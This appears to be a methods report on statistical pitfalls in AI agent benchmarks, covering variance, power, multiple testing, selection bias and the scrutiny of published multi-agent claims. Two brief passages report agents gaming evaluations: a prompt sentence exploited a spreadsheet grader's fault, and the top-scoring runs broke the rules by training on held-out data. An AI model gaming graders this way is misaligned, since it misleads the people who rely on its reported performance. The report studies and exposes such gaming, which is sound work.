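Luck averages out only partly over many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in a set of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points.

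Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers batch requests still occasionally change a word, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word. In two runs on the same Django bug, Qwen3-32B wrote identical text for 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

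The standard deviation between runs differs from the standard error in the first section of this report. For a pass rate of 34.4 percent on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, while the ten runs behind this pass rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Only the standard error includes the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, because every run used the same tasks. Repeating the benchmark a hundred times would therefore give a very precise estimate of the agent's score on those 500 tasks, but no new information about how it does on others.

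### How many runs a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To find how many runs that takes, suppose two agents get n runs each, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

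At the usual 5 percent level, the researcher declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap varies around δ. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80 percent power, the threshold has to sit at that point, so δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

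$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. With δ = 1 point, n is 35.3, so each needs 36, because halving δ quadruples n. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same two numbers.

The formula can also be used to find the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect. With one run of each agent, n is 1 and δ is about 4σ. On a benchmark where σ is 1.5 points, a single-run comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, and many announced improvements are smaller than that.

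For their own task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round 15.7 up to 16. Detecting the widest gap among their six pairings, 0.0095, would take about 20 runs of each pairing. Detecting the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model, 0.0053, would take about 66. Their paper's introduction instead gives roughly 39 to 113 runs because it uses two other gaps, 0.0067 on GLM-5.3 and 0.0039 on GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers picked all four gaps after seeing the data, which tends to overstate them, so the number of runs needed is probably higher.

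*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied the calculation to published results on agent evolution. In this technique, a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, memory or harness, and the software keeps the versions that score higher. The main tables of nine papers contained 171 results that compared a new method with an older one. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six were averaged over more than one evolution run.

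Scores for evolution methods vary both because each run of the method produces different instructions and because the same instructions score differently each time they are tested. Zeng and colleagues measured both variances and used their sum in place of σ². If the true margin between two methods is 3.4 points, a fair comparison needs about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A quarter of the published margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point margin on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs. In a simulation with one run per method, the best of four methods came first 73 percent of the time on ALFWorld but only 33 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

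A result reported without error bars may still be correct. A quarter of the results reached a margin of 6.6 points, which takes only 2 to 6 runs to distinguish from noise. On Terminal-Bench, most of the noise comes from the testing, so scoring each evolved version many times would cut the number of evolution runs needed from 23 to about 3.

### Testing many differences at once

The sample-size formula is for one comparison chosen in advance. If two systems are equally good, a single test still has a 5 percent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Twenty independent tests of equally good systems all avoid this with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

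$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same reasoning to a comparison of 20 genes between patients and controls, where on average one gene will look significant by chance. The number of tests also grows quickly in agent experiments, since comparing every pair of six agents takes 15 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05 and 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 0.05, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. That is true even if the tests aren't independent. Comparing every pair of Vercel's four configurations takes six tests, so the threshold is 0.0083, and the p-value of 0.004 for the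 index against no documentation passes. The increases in cost in the ETH Zurich study have p-values below 0.001, so they would pass even with 50 tests.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) showed that Bonferroni's correction is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is no larger than that threshold, the next is compared with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all the larger ones count as not significant.

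This procedure also keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 0.05. Suppose that k of the m tests compare systems that are equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all k remain to be checked, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false alarm requires at least one of the k p-values to be that small, and the chance of this is at most k × 0.05/k, or 0.05. Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's, so his procedure finds every difference that Bonferroni's would. In Holm's example with ten tests, the chance of detecting both of two medium-sized effects rose from 44 percent with Bonferroni's procedure to 57 percent with Holm's.

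*Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) presents the method as an adjustment to the p-values themselves, which is how most papers now report it. The smallest p-value is multiplied by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and any adjusted value that would be lower than the one before it is raised to match. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used this adjustment when they asked whether switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash helped some harnesses more than others. The unadjusted values below are calculated from the adjusted ones they published.

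| Harnesses compared | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi and OpenCode | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hermes and OpenCode | 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.095 |
| pi and Hermes | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

On its own, the second comparison would have counted as a finding. As one of three, it doesn't.

### Why the best of several variants looks better than it is

A correction makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't shrink the winner's lead, which is usually inflated. Suppose a team tries six equally good versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the true score plus some normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ, so the team keeps the luckiest version. The highest of six normal draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so with σ = 1.5 points, the winner looks on average 1.9 points better than it is. The average is 1.03 standard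 deviations for four versions and 1.77 for 16.

Usually the variants differ somewhat, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a model in which luck accounts for σ²/(σ² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average variant, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. When the two are equal, half the lead should disappear on a fresh test.

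Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in a study whose hypotheses and analysis plan they published before collecting data. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a version whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Zeng and colleagues saw the same effect on Terminal-Bench, where evolution runs logged gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested the same versions, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

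The remedy is to score the original and the winner on tasks the team never used to pick the winner. Hu and Tang found that 64 such questions remove the bias on average, although a single estimate can still be off by about 6 points.

Unreported trials have the same effect, and a reader can't correct for them without knowing how many there were. If a team tests 20 new prompts that are no better than the old one and reports only the one with p = 0.03, the post looks sound because it contains a single test. But the chance of finding such a prompt is the same as if the team had reported all 20. Publishing the best score from five runs of one agent also inflates the result, by about 1.16σ on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating these systems, warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. A reader can divide 0.05 by the published p-value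 to find how many trials a result could be corrected for and still be significant. A p-value of 0.01 allows for five trials, and Vercel's 0.004 allows for 12.

Picking the best run is reasonable when the aim is to get a good program rather than to rate the agent that wrote it. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, keeping the best of three attempts improved the median delivered program by 0.0081. That gain was real on the million test flights, because the scores used for choosing were precise and the team keeps the program it chose. On flights from the following year, the gain shrank to 0.0022. The attempts must also follow the rules. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from runs that broke them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation.

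### One success in k attempts, or success in all of them

Benchmarks often build this kind of selection into the score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates the first with dice. An agent that succeeds only when a 20-sided die shows 20 has a success rate of 5 percent, a pass@25 of 72 percent and a pass@100 of 99.4 percent. (One of Brooker's other figures is slightly off. A six-sided die has a pass@3 of 42 percent, since 1 − (5/6)³ = 0.42, and the post has 45.)

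Dice have the same chance on every throw, but an agent's chances vary from task to task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured both quantities for five attempts:

| Agent | At least one of five | Average single attempt | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4 percent chance of solving each task on each run, then over five runs it would solve 88 percent of tasks at least once (1 − 0.656⁵) and 0.5 percent every time (0.344⁵). The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never. A reader therefore can't work out pass@k from an average pass rate, or the reverse, without results for each task.

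The choice of measure can easily change a score more than a new model would. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 is 18.5 points higher than its single-attempt score, so comparing one product's pass@5 with another's single-attempt score could show a large lead between equally good products. Brooker thinks people who use agents care mostly about pass^k (whether all k attempts succeed), since nobody is pleased with a tool that works once in ten tries. Brooker accepts pass@k (whether at least one of k attempts succeeds) when tasks are simple, a reliable automatic check identifies the success, and no person has to look at the failures. A coding agent may meet those conditions if a good test suite checks its work.

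### When a small test is enough

Many developers would reply that they can't run every change 36 times and don't need to when effects are large. By the formula, at σ = 1.5 points, a difference of 10 points needs only one run of each agent. Anthropic recommends starting with a small test set for the same reason, but adds that mature agents may need larger and harder ones.

But σ is larger on a small test set. On 20 tasks that the agent passes about half the time, σ can reach 11 points, so the 4σ rule requires a difference of about 44 points. With 50 such tasks, the required difference is about 28 points.

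Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data include both easy and hard comparisons. In their second experiment, all 302 runs that followed the rules beat the original program, so almost any single run would have shown that the agents were useful, but dozens of runs were not enough to rank them. Large differences in cost were also clear without a significance test. On one model, three runs with pi cost between 5 and 11 cents each at list prices, while three with Claude Code cost between $1.21 and $2.95, mostly because the host had failed to reuse text it had already processed.

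A large gain can come from a fault in the grading rather than a better agent. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest gains reported for agent evolution, many of them between 10 and 40 points. Adding a single sentence to the original instructions reproduced a median of 90 percent of the gain, and that sentence typically exploited a grading fault. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read spreadsheets without recalculating them and treated every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could score much higher by writing plain values. After the researchers repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because the same trick would have raised the score every time.

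## Anthropic's 90.2 percent gain from using several agents

An agent can also score higher because it uses more computation on each task. This may partly explain one of the most repeated figures about AI agents, which comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). The post describes Research, a feature of the Claude assistant that answers questions by searching the web and the user's documents.

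A lead agent plans the work and starts several helper agents. Each helper searches separately and has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The helpers report back to the lead agent, which either starts more of them or writes the answer. On an internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. In Anthropic's example, the task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

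Anthropic did not publish the two scores behind the 90.2 percent gain, or the number of questions or runs. The post mentions about 20 queries, but those were the developers' starting set for testing early versions. Anthropic also used an LLM judge to give each answer a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, based on accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. Anthropic found that this judge's ratings matched human judgments better than the other methods it tried, but did not publish the rate of agreement or say whether the 90.2 percent came from this judge.

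### Relative and absolute gains

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the old score. An absolute gain is the difference in percentage points. A rise from 10 to 19 percent and a rise from 50 to 95 percent are both relative gains of 90 percent:

$$\frac{19-10}{10}=\frac{95-50}{50}=0.90.$$

The absolute gains are 9 points and 45 points. An agent that scores 19 percent still fails about four times in five, while one that scores 95 percent fails one time in twenty.

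Anthropic did not specify whether the 90.2 percent gain was relative or absolute. It is almost certainly relative, because an absolute gain of 90.2 points would mean the single agent scored below 10. If scores ran from 0 to 100, the multi-agent system scored at most 100, so the single agent scored at most 100/1.902, or 52.6. The absolute gain was therefore at most 47.4 points, and it could have been far smaller.

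The counting method from the Vercel case gives a minimum test size if the grader marked every attempt pass or fail and Anthropic calculated the gain from the raw counts. The ratio of the two pass counts must then round to 1.902. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 78 and 41, so each system would have made at least 78 attempts, more than running the 20 starting queries once would provide. But if Anthropic averaged scores between 0 and 1, almost any number of questions could produce the figure, so the size of the test remains unknown. The decimal place also means little, because with 78 passes for the team and 41 for the single agent, one more pass for the team would have raised the gain from 90.2 to 92.7 percent.

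### What "explained 80 percent of the variance" means

Another much-quoted figure in the post comes from a different test, BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reported that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, and that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent.

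Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. To find how much of it token use explains, an analyst fits a line that predicts each score y from the tokens spent, and compares the errors of those predictions (ŷ) with the errors from always guessing the average (ȳ):

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}.$$

If the line leaves a fifth of the original squared error, R² is 0.80, and token use "explains" 80 percent of the variance. For a straight line with one factor, the correlation is then about 0.89.

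A close correlation does not show that using more tokens causes success. An agent that finds a promising lead may keep working, while one that finds nothing may stop early. In that case, the prospect of success causes the higher token use. Persistence could also cause both the token use and the success.

The percentage of variance explained by token use also depends on which agents the analyst included. Suppose differences in token use contribute 80 units of variance and everything else contributes 20. Among agents whose token use varied half as much, token use would contribute only a quarter as much variance, or 20 units, because variance grows with the square of the spread. It would then explain only 50 percent of the variance, even though each extra token had the same effect on performance as before. Anthropic did not state how many data points it had or whether they were single attempts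 or averages. Averaging removes some of the random variation, which usually raises the percentage.

Anthropic measured the 90.2 percent gain on other questions, so the 80 percent figure also doesn't mean that tokens produced 80 percent of that gain. Finding out what extra tokens do requires changing the token budget and measuring the score.

### Giving both systems the same budget

In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, although the ratio on the internal test may have been different. The 90.2 percent gain combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of using more tokens. Anthropic acknowledged this, writing that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

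An equal-budget comparison lets both systems use the same amount of computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows why this matters, using results from Choi and colleagues averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairings. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time. When five copies of the model debated, they scored 71.5 percent, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among their five pre-debate answers scored 74.7 percent. Voting used less computation than debating and scored higher, so the gain came from asking the model five times rather than from the debate.

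*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. Thinking tokens are the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The study tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and two of the teams. In the sequential team, agents worked on successive steps and passed messages along.

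| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams did better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. For the single agent, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 tokens added almost 13 points, and raising it to 10,000 added less than one more.

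Token use was not perfectly equal, since a model need not use its whole budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone. That favoured the team, so it strengthens the result. However, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up, an exception that doesn't show in the averages. Telling the single agent to think longer usually closed part of that gap.

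In *At Equal Inference Cost* (September 2026), Dylan, Brennan and colleagues tested agents that act, using one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 134 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld and 80 online shopping tasks from WebShop. They compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor that chose the actions and a critic that stepped in when the work stalled. On ALFWorld, the team solved 103 tasks and the single agent 101. Nine tasks were solved only by the team and seven only by the single agent, which gives a p-value of 0.80. On WebShop, the team's average score was lower (0.185 against 0.245), but this difference could also be chance.

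Despite the paper's title, the two systems had about the same number of model calls only while the researchers tuned their prompts. In the ALFWorld test itself, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task and still did not clearly outperform the single agent. The team was at a disadvantage in tuning, where it got 64 practice attempts to the single agent's 132 because each of its attempts took more calls. When the researchers equalised the practice attempts instead, both systems scored 73.9 percent.

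A tie on 134 tasks is still weak evidence that the two are equal, because the 95 percent interval for the team's advantage runs from about −4 to +7 points. The abstract also overstates how little the extra roles did. Dylan and colleagues wrote there that the planner and critic "do not change the executor's decision", but by their own count the critic changed the chosen action 66 of the 163 times it commented.

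### Evidence in favour of teams

In May 2026, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro and estimated each method's processing time. At comparable processing times, voting among independent answers scored 68.7 percent, debate scored 70.0 percent, and mixture-of-agents, in which later copies of the model combine the answers of several earlier copies, scored 71.4 percent.

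Each score is uncertain by about 3 points. The gap between the top and bottom scores is 2.7 points, with an interval of about −1 to +7 if they are treated as separate samples. Comparing the methods question by question would probably narrow that interval. The scores are also the best for each method, chosen on the same questions. The two multi-agent methods had more settings to vary than voting did, which tends to inflate their best scores. The researchers saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which supports their findings.

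Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Wunderlich and colleagues. In 474 comparisons with baselines that used several answers or a matched budget, teams of agents trailed by an average of 4.2 points. In the comparisons with a matched budget, they trailed by an average of 1.2 points. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a second baseline, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the baseline combined several answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the averages don't show how often teams help in general. A pre-registered test, like the one from October 2026 in the next section, is less open to this kind of selection.

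Some conditions seem to favour teams. Tran and Kiela argue that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so a single agent that uses its text perfectly has nothing to gain from messages. Real models do not use it perfectly. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens in the text with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70 percent the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. Anchan and Sen (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, where splitting a task helps when the errors avoided by starting each part with a fresh context outweigh the errors introduced by handing work over.

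An experiment in *PACE* shows how much accuracy can be lost when agents have to pass information to one another. Five copies of a small Llama model each saw only part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. They chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time when they debated and 1.0 percent when they voted, using nearly the same number of tokens. Random guessing would score 25 percent. A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

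Anthropic's example is different because the evidence may not fit in one agent's context window. None of these equal-budget experiments involved gathering hundreds of facts from the web, so they do not refute the claim about broad searches. *WebSwarm* (2026) supports that claim. Its system repeatedly delegates parts of a search to further agents, and it beat single agents on four web-search benchmarks. But this result is evidence for delegation itself only if the single agents had the same budget.

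A broad search does not always need several agents, either. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) let one agent make several tool calls at once. With GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, it scored 62.2 percent on BrowseComp, above the 54.9 percent previously reported for GPT-5 at high effort. The harnesses differed, so the parallel calls may not explain the whole gap. Still, a single agent that searches in parallel would have been a stronger baseline for Anthropic's multi-agent system than one making "slow, sequential searches".

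### What Anthropic disclosed and what later summaries dropped

Anthropic stated most of the important limits itself. It reported how many tokens the system uses and wrote that only valuable tasks justify that use. It limited the claim to broad questions that split into independent parts, and said most coding is a poor fit. Its own system uses one agent for simple fact-finding and more than ten helpers only for complex research. The post also describes failures that outsiders could not have seen, such as early versions that started 50 helpers for a simple question.

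The engineers were describing Research, a product already in use that Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) had announced two months earlier. Customers' use of it doesn't show that several agents outperform one agent with the same budget, but a customer may not need that comparison. If a single agent fills its context window before it has read everything, paying 3.75 times as much for a complete answer can be reasonable.

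The post persuaded the software developer Willison (2025), who wrote in *Anthropic* a day later of being "sold on multi-agent LLM systems now" after long scepticism. The blog entry quotes at length the token cost and the limit to broad searches, but leaves out the passage on coding and other unsuitable tasks.

Other summaries lost more:

- ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025) opens with a summary that puts the 90.2 percent and the 80 percent in one sentence, as if they came from the same test. The body of the article correctly attributes the second figure to BrowseComp.
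- The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* keeps the token cost but attributes the 80 percent to internal testing.
- In *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, token use "drives" 80 percent of the variance, which turns a correlation into a cause.
- Data Thinking Notes' *Anthropic's Multi‑Agent Research System* has "90% Performance Boost" in its headline, with no mention of the kind of task.

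The news site daily.dev's summary of ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* attributes the 90 percent gain to "parallel processing and dynamic adaptation", although Anthropic had given token spending as the main reason. The summary also puts "15x more tokens" beside a comparison with single agents, so a reader would think the system uses 15 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's figures imply 3.75 times as many.

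A short summary of the post can still include the limits of its result. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* states in a few lines that the test was internal, what type of question it covered, and how the system's token use compares with a chat's. However, it too gives the 80 percent figure without naming BrowseComp.

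## Google's 45 percent rule and its 17-fold error figure

Anthropic described the kind of question that suits several agents, but offered no measurable test for it. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for one in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They reported that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can do about 45 percent of the tasks, and that agents working separately "amplify errors 17.2×". The preprint came out in December 2025, and a Google blog post followed in January. By April 2026 the researchers had added two benchmarks and revised many of the numbers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study under a new title.

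### Five arrangements of agents

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The teams typically had three agents, and some also had an orchestrator. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step merges their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and reviews what the other agents send back. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

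The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in each of the five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. One benchmark had 50 tasks and the others had 100 each.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +28 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +3 |
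| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether the work can be split between agents. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, but in Minecraft every item an agent crafts changes the inventory available for the next step.

The paper describes the arrangements as matched for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but their step limits differed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, while the three workers in a centralised team could each take 3 steps per round for up to 5 rounds, or 45 steps in all. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centralised team took 27.7. Some of the gain on financial analysis could therefore come from the extra steps.

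### Errors amplified 17.2 times

Measurement validity is the degree to which a number measures what it is said to measure. The December version defined error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and called it "relative failure probability". A value of 17.2 is impossible here under that definition.

An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a 17.2-fold rise needs a starting rate of at most 1/17.2, or 5.8 percent. The single agents failed far more often than that. The table containing the 17.2 also lists average success rates of 46.6 percent for single agents and 37.0 percent for independent teams, so the ratio of their failure rates is

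$$\frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466}=\frac{0.630}{0.534}\approx 1.18.$$

Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time, and independent teams failed 18 percent more often than that. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often as a single agent (1/0.534). Centralised teams, which have a published amplification of 4.4, succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, so they failed 1.01 times as often as single agents.

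Other results in the paper don't fit a 17-fold rise either. Independent teams had only 4.6 percent more factual errors than single agents, and teams whose agents checked each other's work had 22.7 percent fewer.

The April version separates two measures. The ratio of task errors is about 1.1 to 1.3, while the figures from 4.4 to 17.2 come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces, the records of their work. The trace measure may capture something real, since agents could repeat a mistake many times in their traces without changing whether the final answer is right. But someone choosing a team design mostly wants to know how often the final answer will be wrong, which the trace measure doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues also used one trace value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the 17.2 figure can't show on which benchmarks independent teams are riskier.

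The press accounts implied that the figure was the task measure. Google's blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature". A reader would conclude that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. The description also fails if read literally, because the share of mistakes that reach the result can't exceed 1. In February, InfoQ's *Google Explores Scaling Principles for Multi-Agent Coordination* repeated the figure as "~17×" for mistakes that spread unchecked, though it quoted sceptical readers, one of whom doubted that an 8 percent gain would justify adding a coordinator. Neither account gave the single agent's error rate. Both appeared before the April version drew the distinction, but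 the December preprint already contained the success rates needed for the division above.

### Where the 45 percent comes from

The threshold comes from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from features such as the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Another feature is the baseline, the success rate of a single agent with the same model on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues standardised every feature, measuring it in standard deviations above or below its average.

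Let a be the standardised logarithm of the number of agents (plus one), and s the standardised baseline. In the April version, the two terms behind the threshold are

$$0.040\,a-0.236\,s\,a=a\,(0.040-0.236\,s).$$

The term with both s and a is an interaction, which lets the effect of adding agents depend on the baseline. Adding agents raises the predicted success rate when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. The change happens where the bracket is zero:

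$$s^*=\frac{0.040}{0.236}\approx 0.17.$$

So the equation puts the threshold 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 percent.

That conversion is hard to reproduce. In the December version, the threshold was 0.063/0.408, or 0.154 standard deviations above the average single-agent score of 46.6 percent, so it should be higher than 46.6 percent, not 45. The averages on the four benchmarks alone have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, which would put the threshold at 46.6 + 0.154 × 13.5, or about 49 percent. The discrepancy shows that 45 isn't a precise figure, though a few points hardly matter to someone choosing a design.

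A more serious problem is that the derivation leaves out part of the effect of adding agents. The equation has separate terms for coordination overhead, messages and duplicated work, which all change with the number of agents. A centralised team, for example, took 285 percent more turns than a single agent. Setting only the two terms above to zero assumes that the overhead stays the same, so the result is not the point where the whole effect of adding agents is zero.

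Some worked examples in the December version are also wrong because they put raw values into an equation built for standardised ones. One gives overhead an effect of −1,159 on a success rate that can only vary between 0 and 1. Another, meant to show that inefficiency hurts teams on tasks with many tools, gives a penalty of 2.46 for the single agent and 0.39 for the hybrid team, the reverse of the conclusion drawn from it.

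### What changed when two benchmarks were added

Kim and colleagues added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench in the later version, bringing the total to 260 configurations. Because these benchmarks are expensive to run, the team tested each configuration on only 20 tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a single success rate extends about 20 percentage points in each direction.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
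|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Baseline × number of agents (capability) | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Error amplification × number of tools | −0.097 (p = 0.007) | +0.022 (p = 0.33) |
| Threshold, in standard deviations | 0.154 | 0.170 |

Cross-validated R², which is measured only on configurations left out of the fit, fell by more than a quarter. The interaction behind the threshold shrank by over 40 percent and the tool interaction by 71 percent. The claim that errors spread more in systems with many tools lost its support, since its coefficient changed sign and could easily be due to chance. Revising estimates after collecting more data is good practice, but changes this large mean the December values depended heavily on which four benchmarks were in the study.

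The December version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results on a benchmark left out of the fit. This should have looked suspicious, because an unfamiliar benchmark ought to be harder to predict than a new configuration on a familiar one, for which R² was 0.513. The April version no longer relies on the 0.89 figure and describes prediction across benchmarks as a challenge.

Both versions report that the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations. Kim and Liu wrote of "unseen task configurations", but the April version says the test was within domains, so the equation had been fitted to other configurations from the same benchmarks. It did worse on the web research benchmark with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would score highest for all three, but a centralised or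 decentralised team did each time.

### 260 results from six benchmarks

Ordinary standard errors assume that each of the 260 rows is separate evidence, but the rows come in clusters. Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, for example, so the study has only six observations of how tool count matters, however many models it tests. And if planning in Minecraft suits single agents for a reason the equation leaves out, its predictions will be off in a similar way for every row from that benchmark.

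Cluster-robust standard errors allow for this by adding up the errors within each benchmark before estimating how much a coefficient could vary, so errors in the same direction accumulate instead of counting as independent noise. When Kim and colleagues used them, some standard errors grew by a factor of up to 2.9. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the largest increase is what one would expect from about 31 independent rows (260/2.9²).

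| Term | Ordinary p-value | Cluster-robust p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001 | 0.004 |
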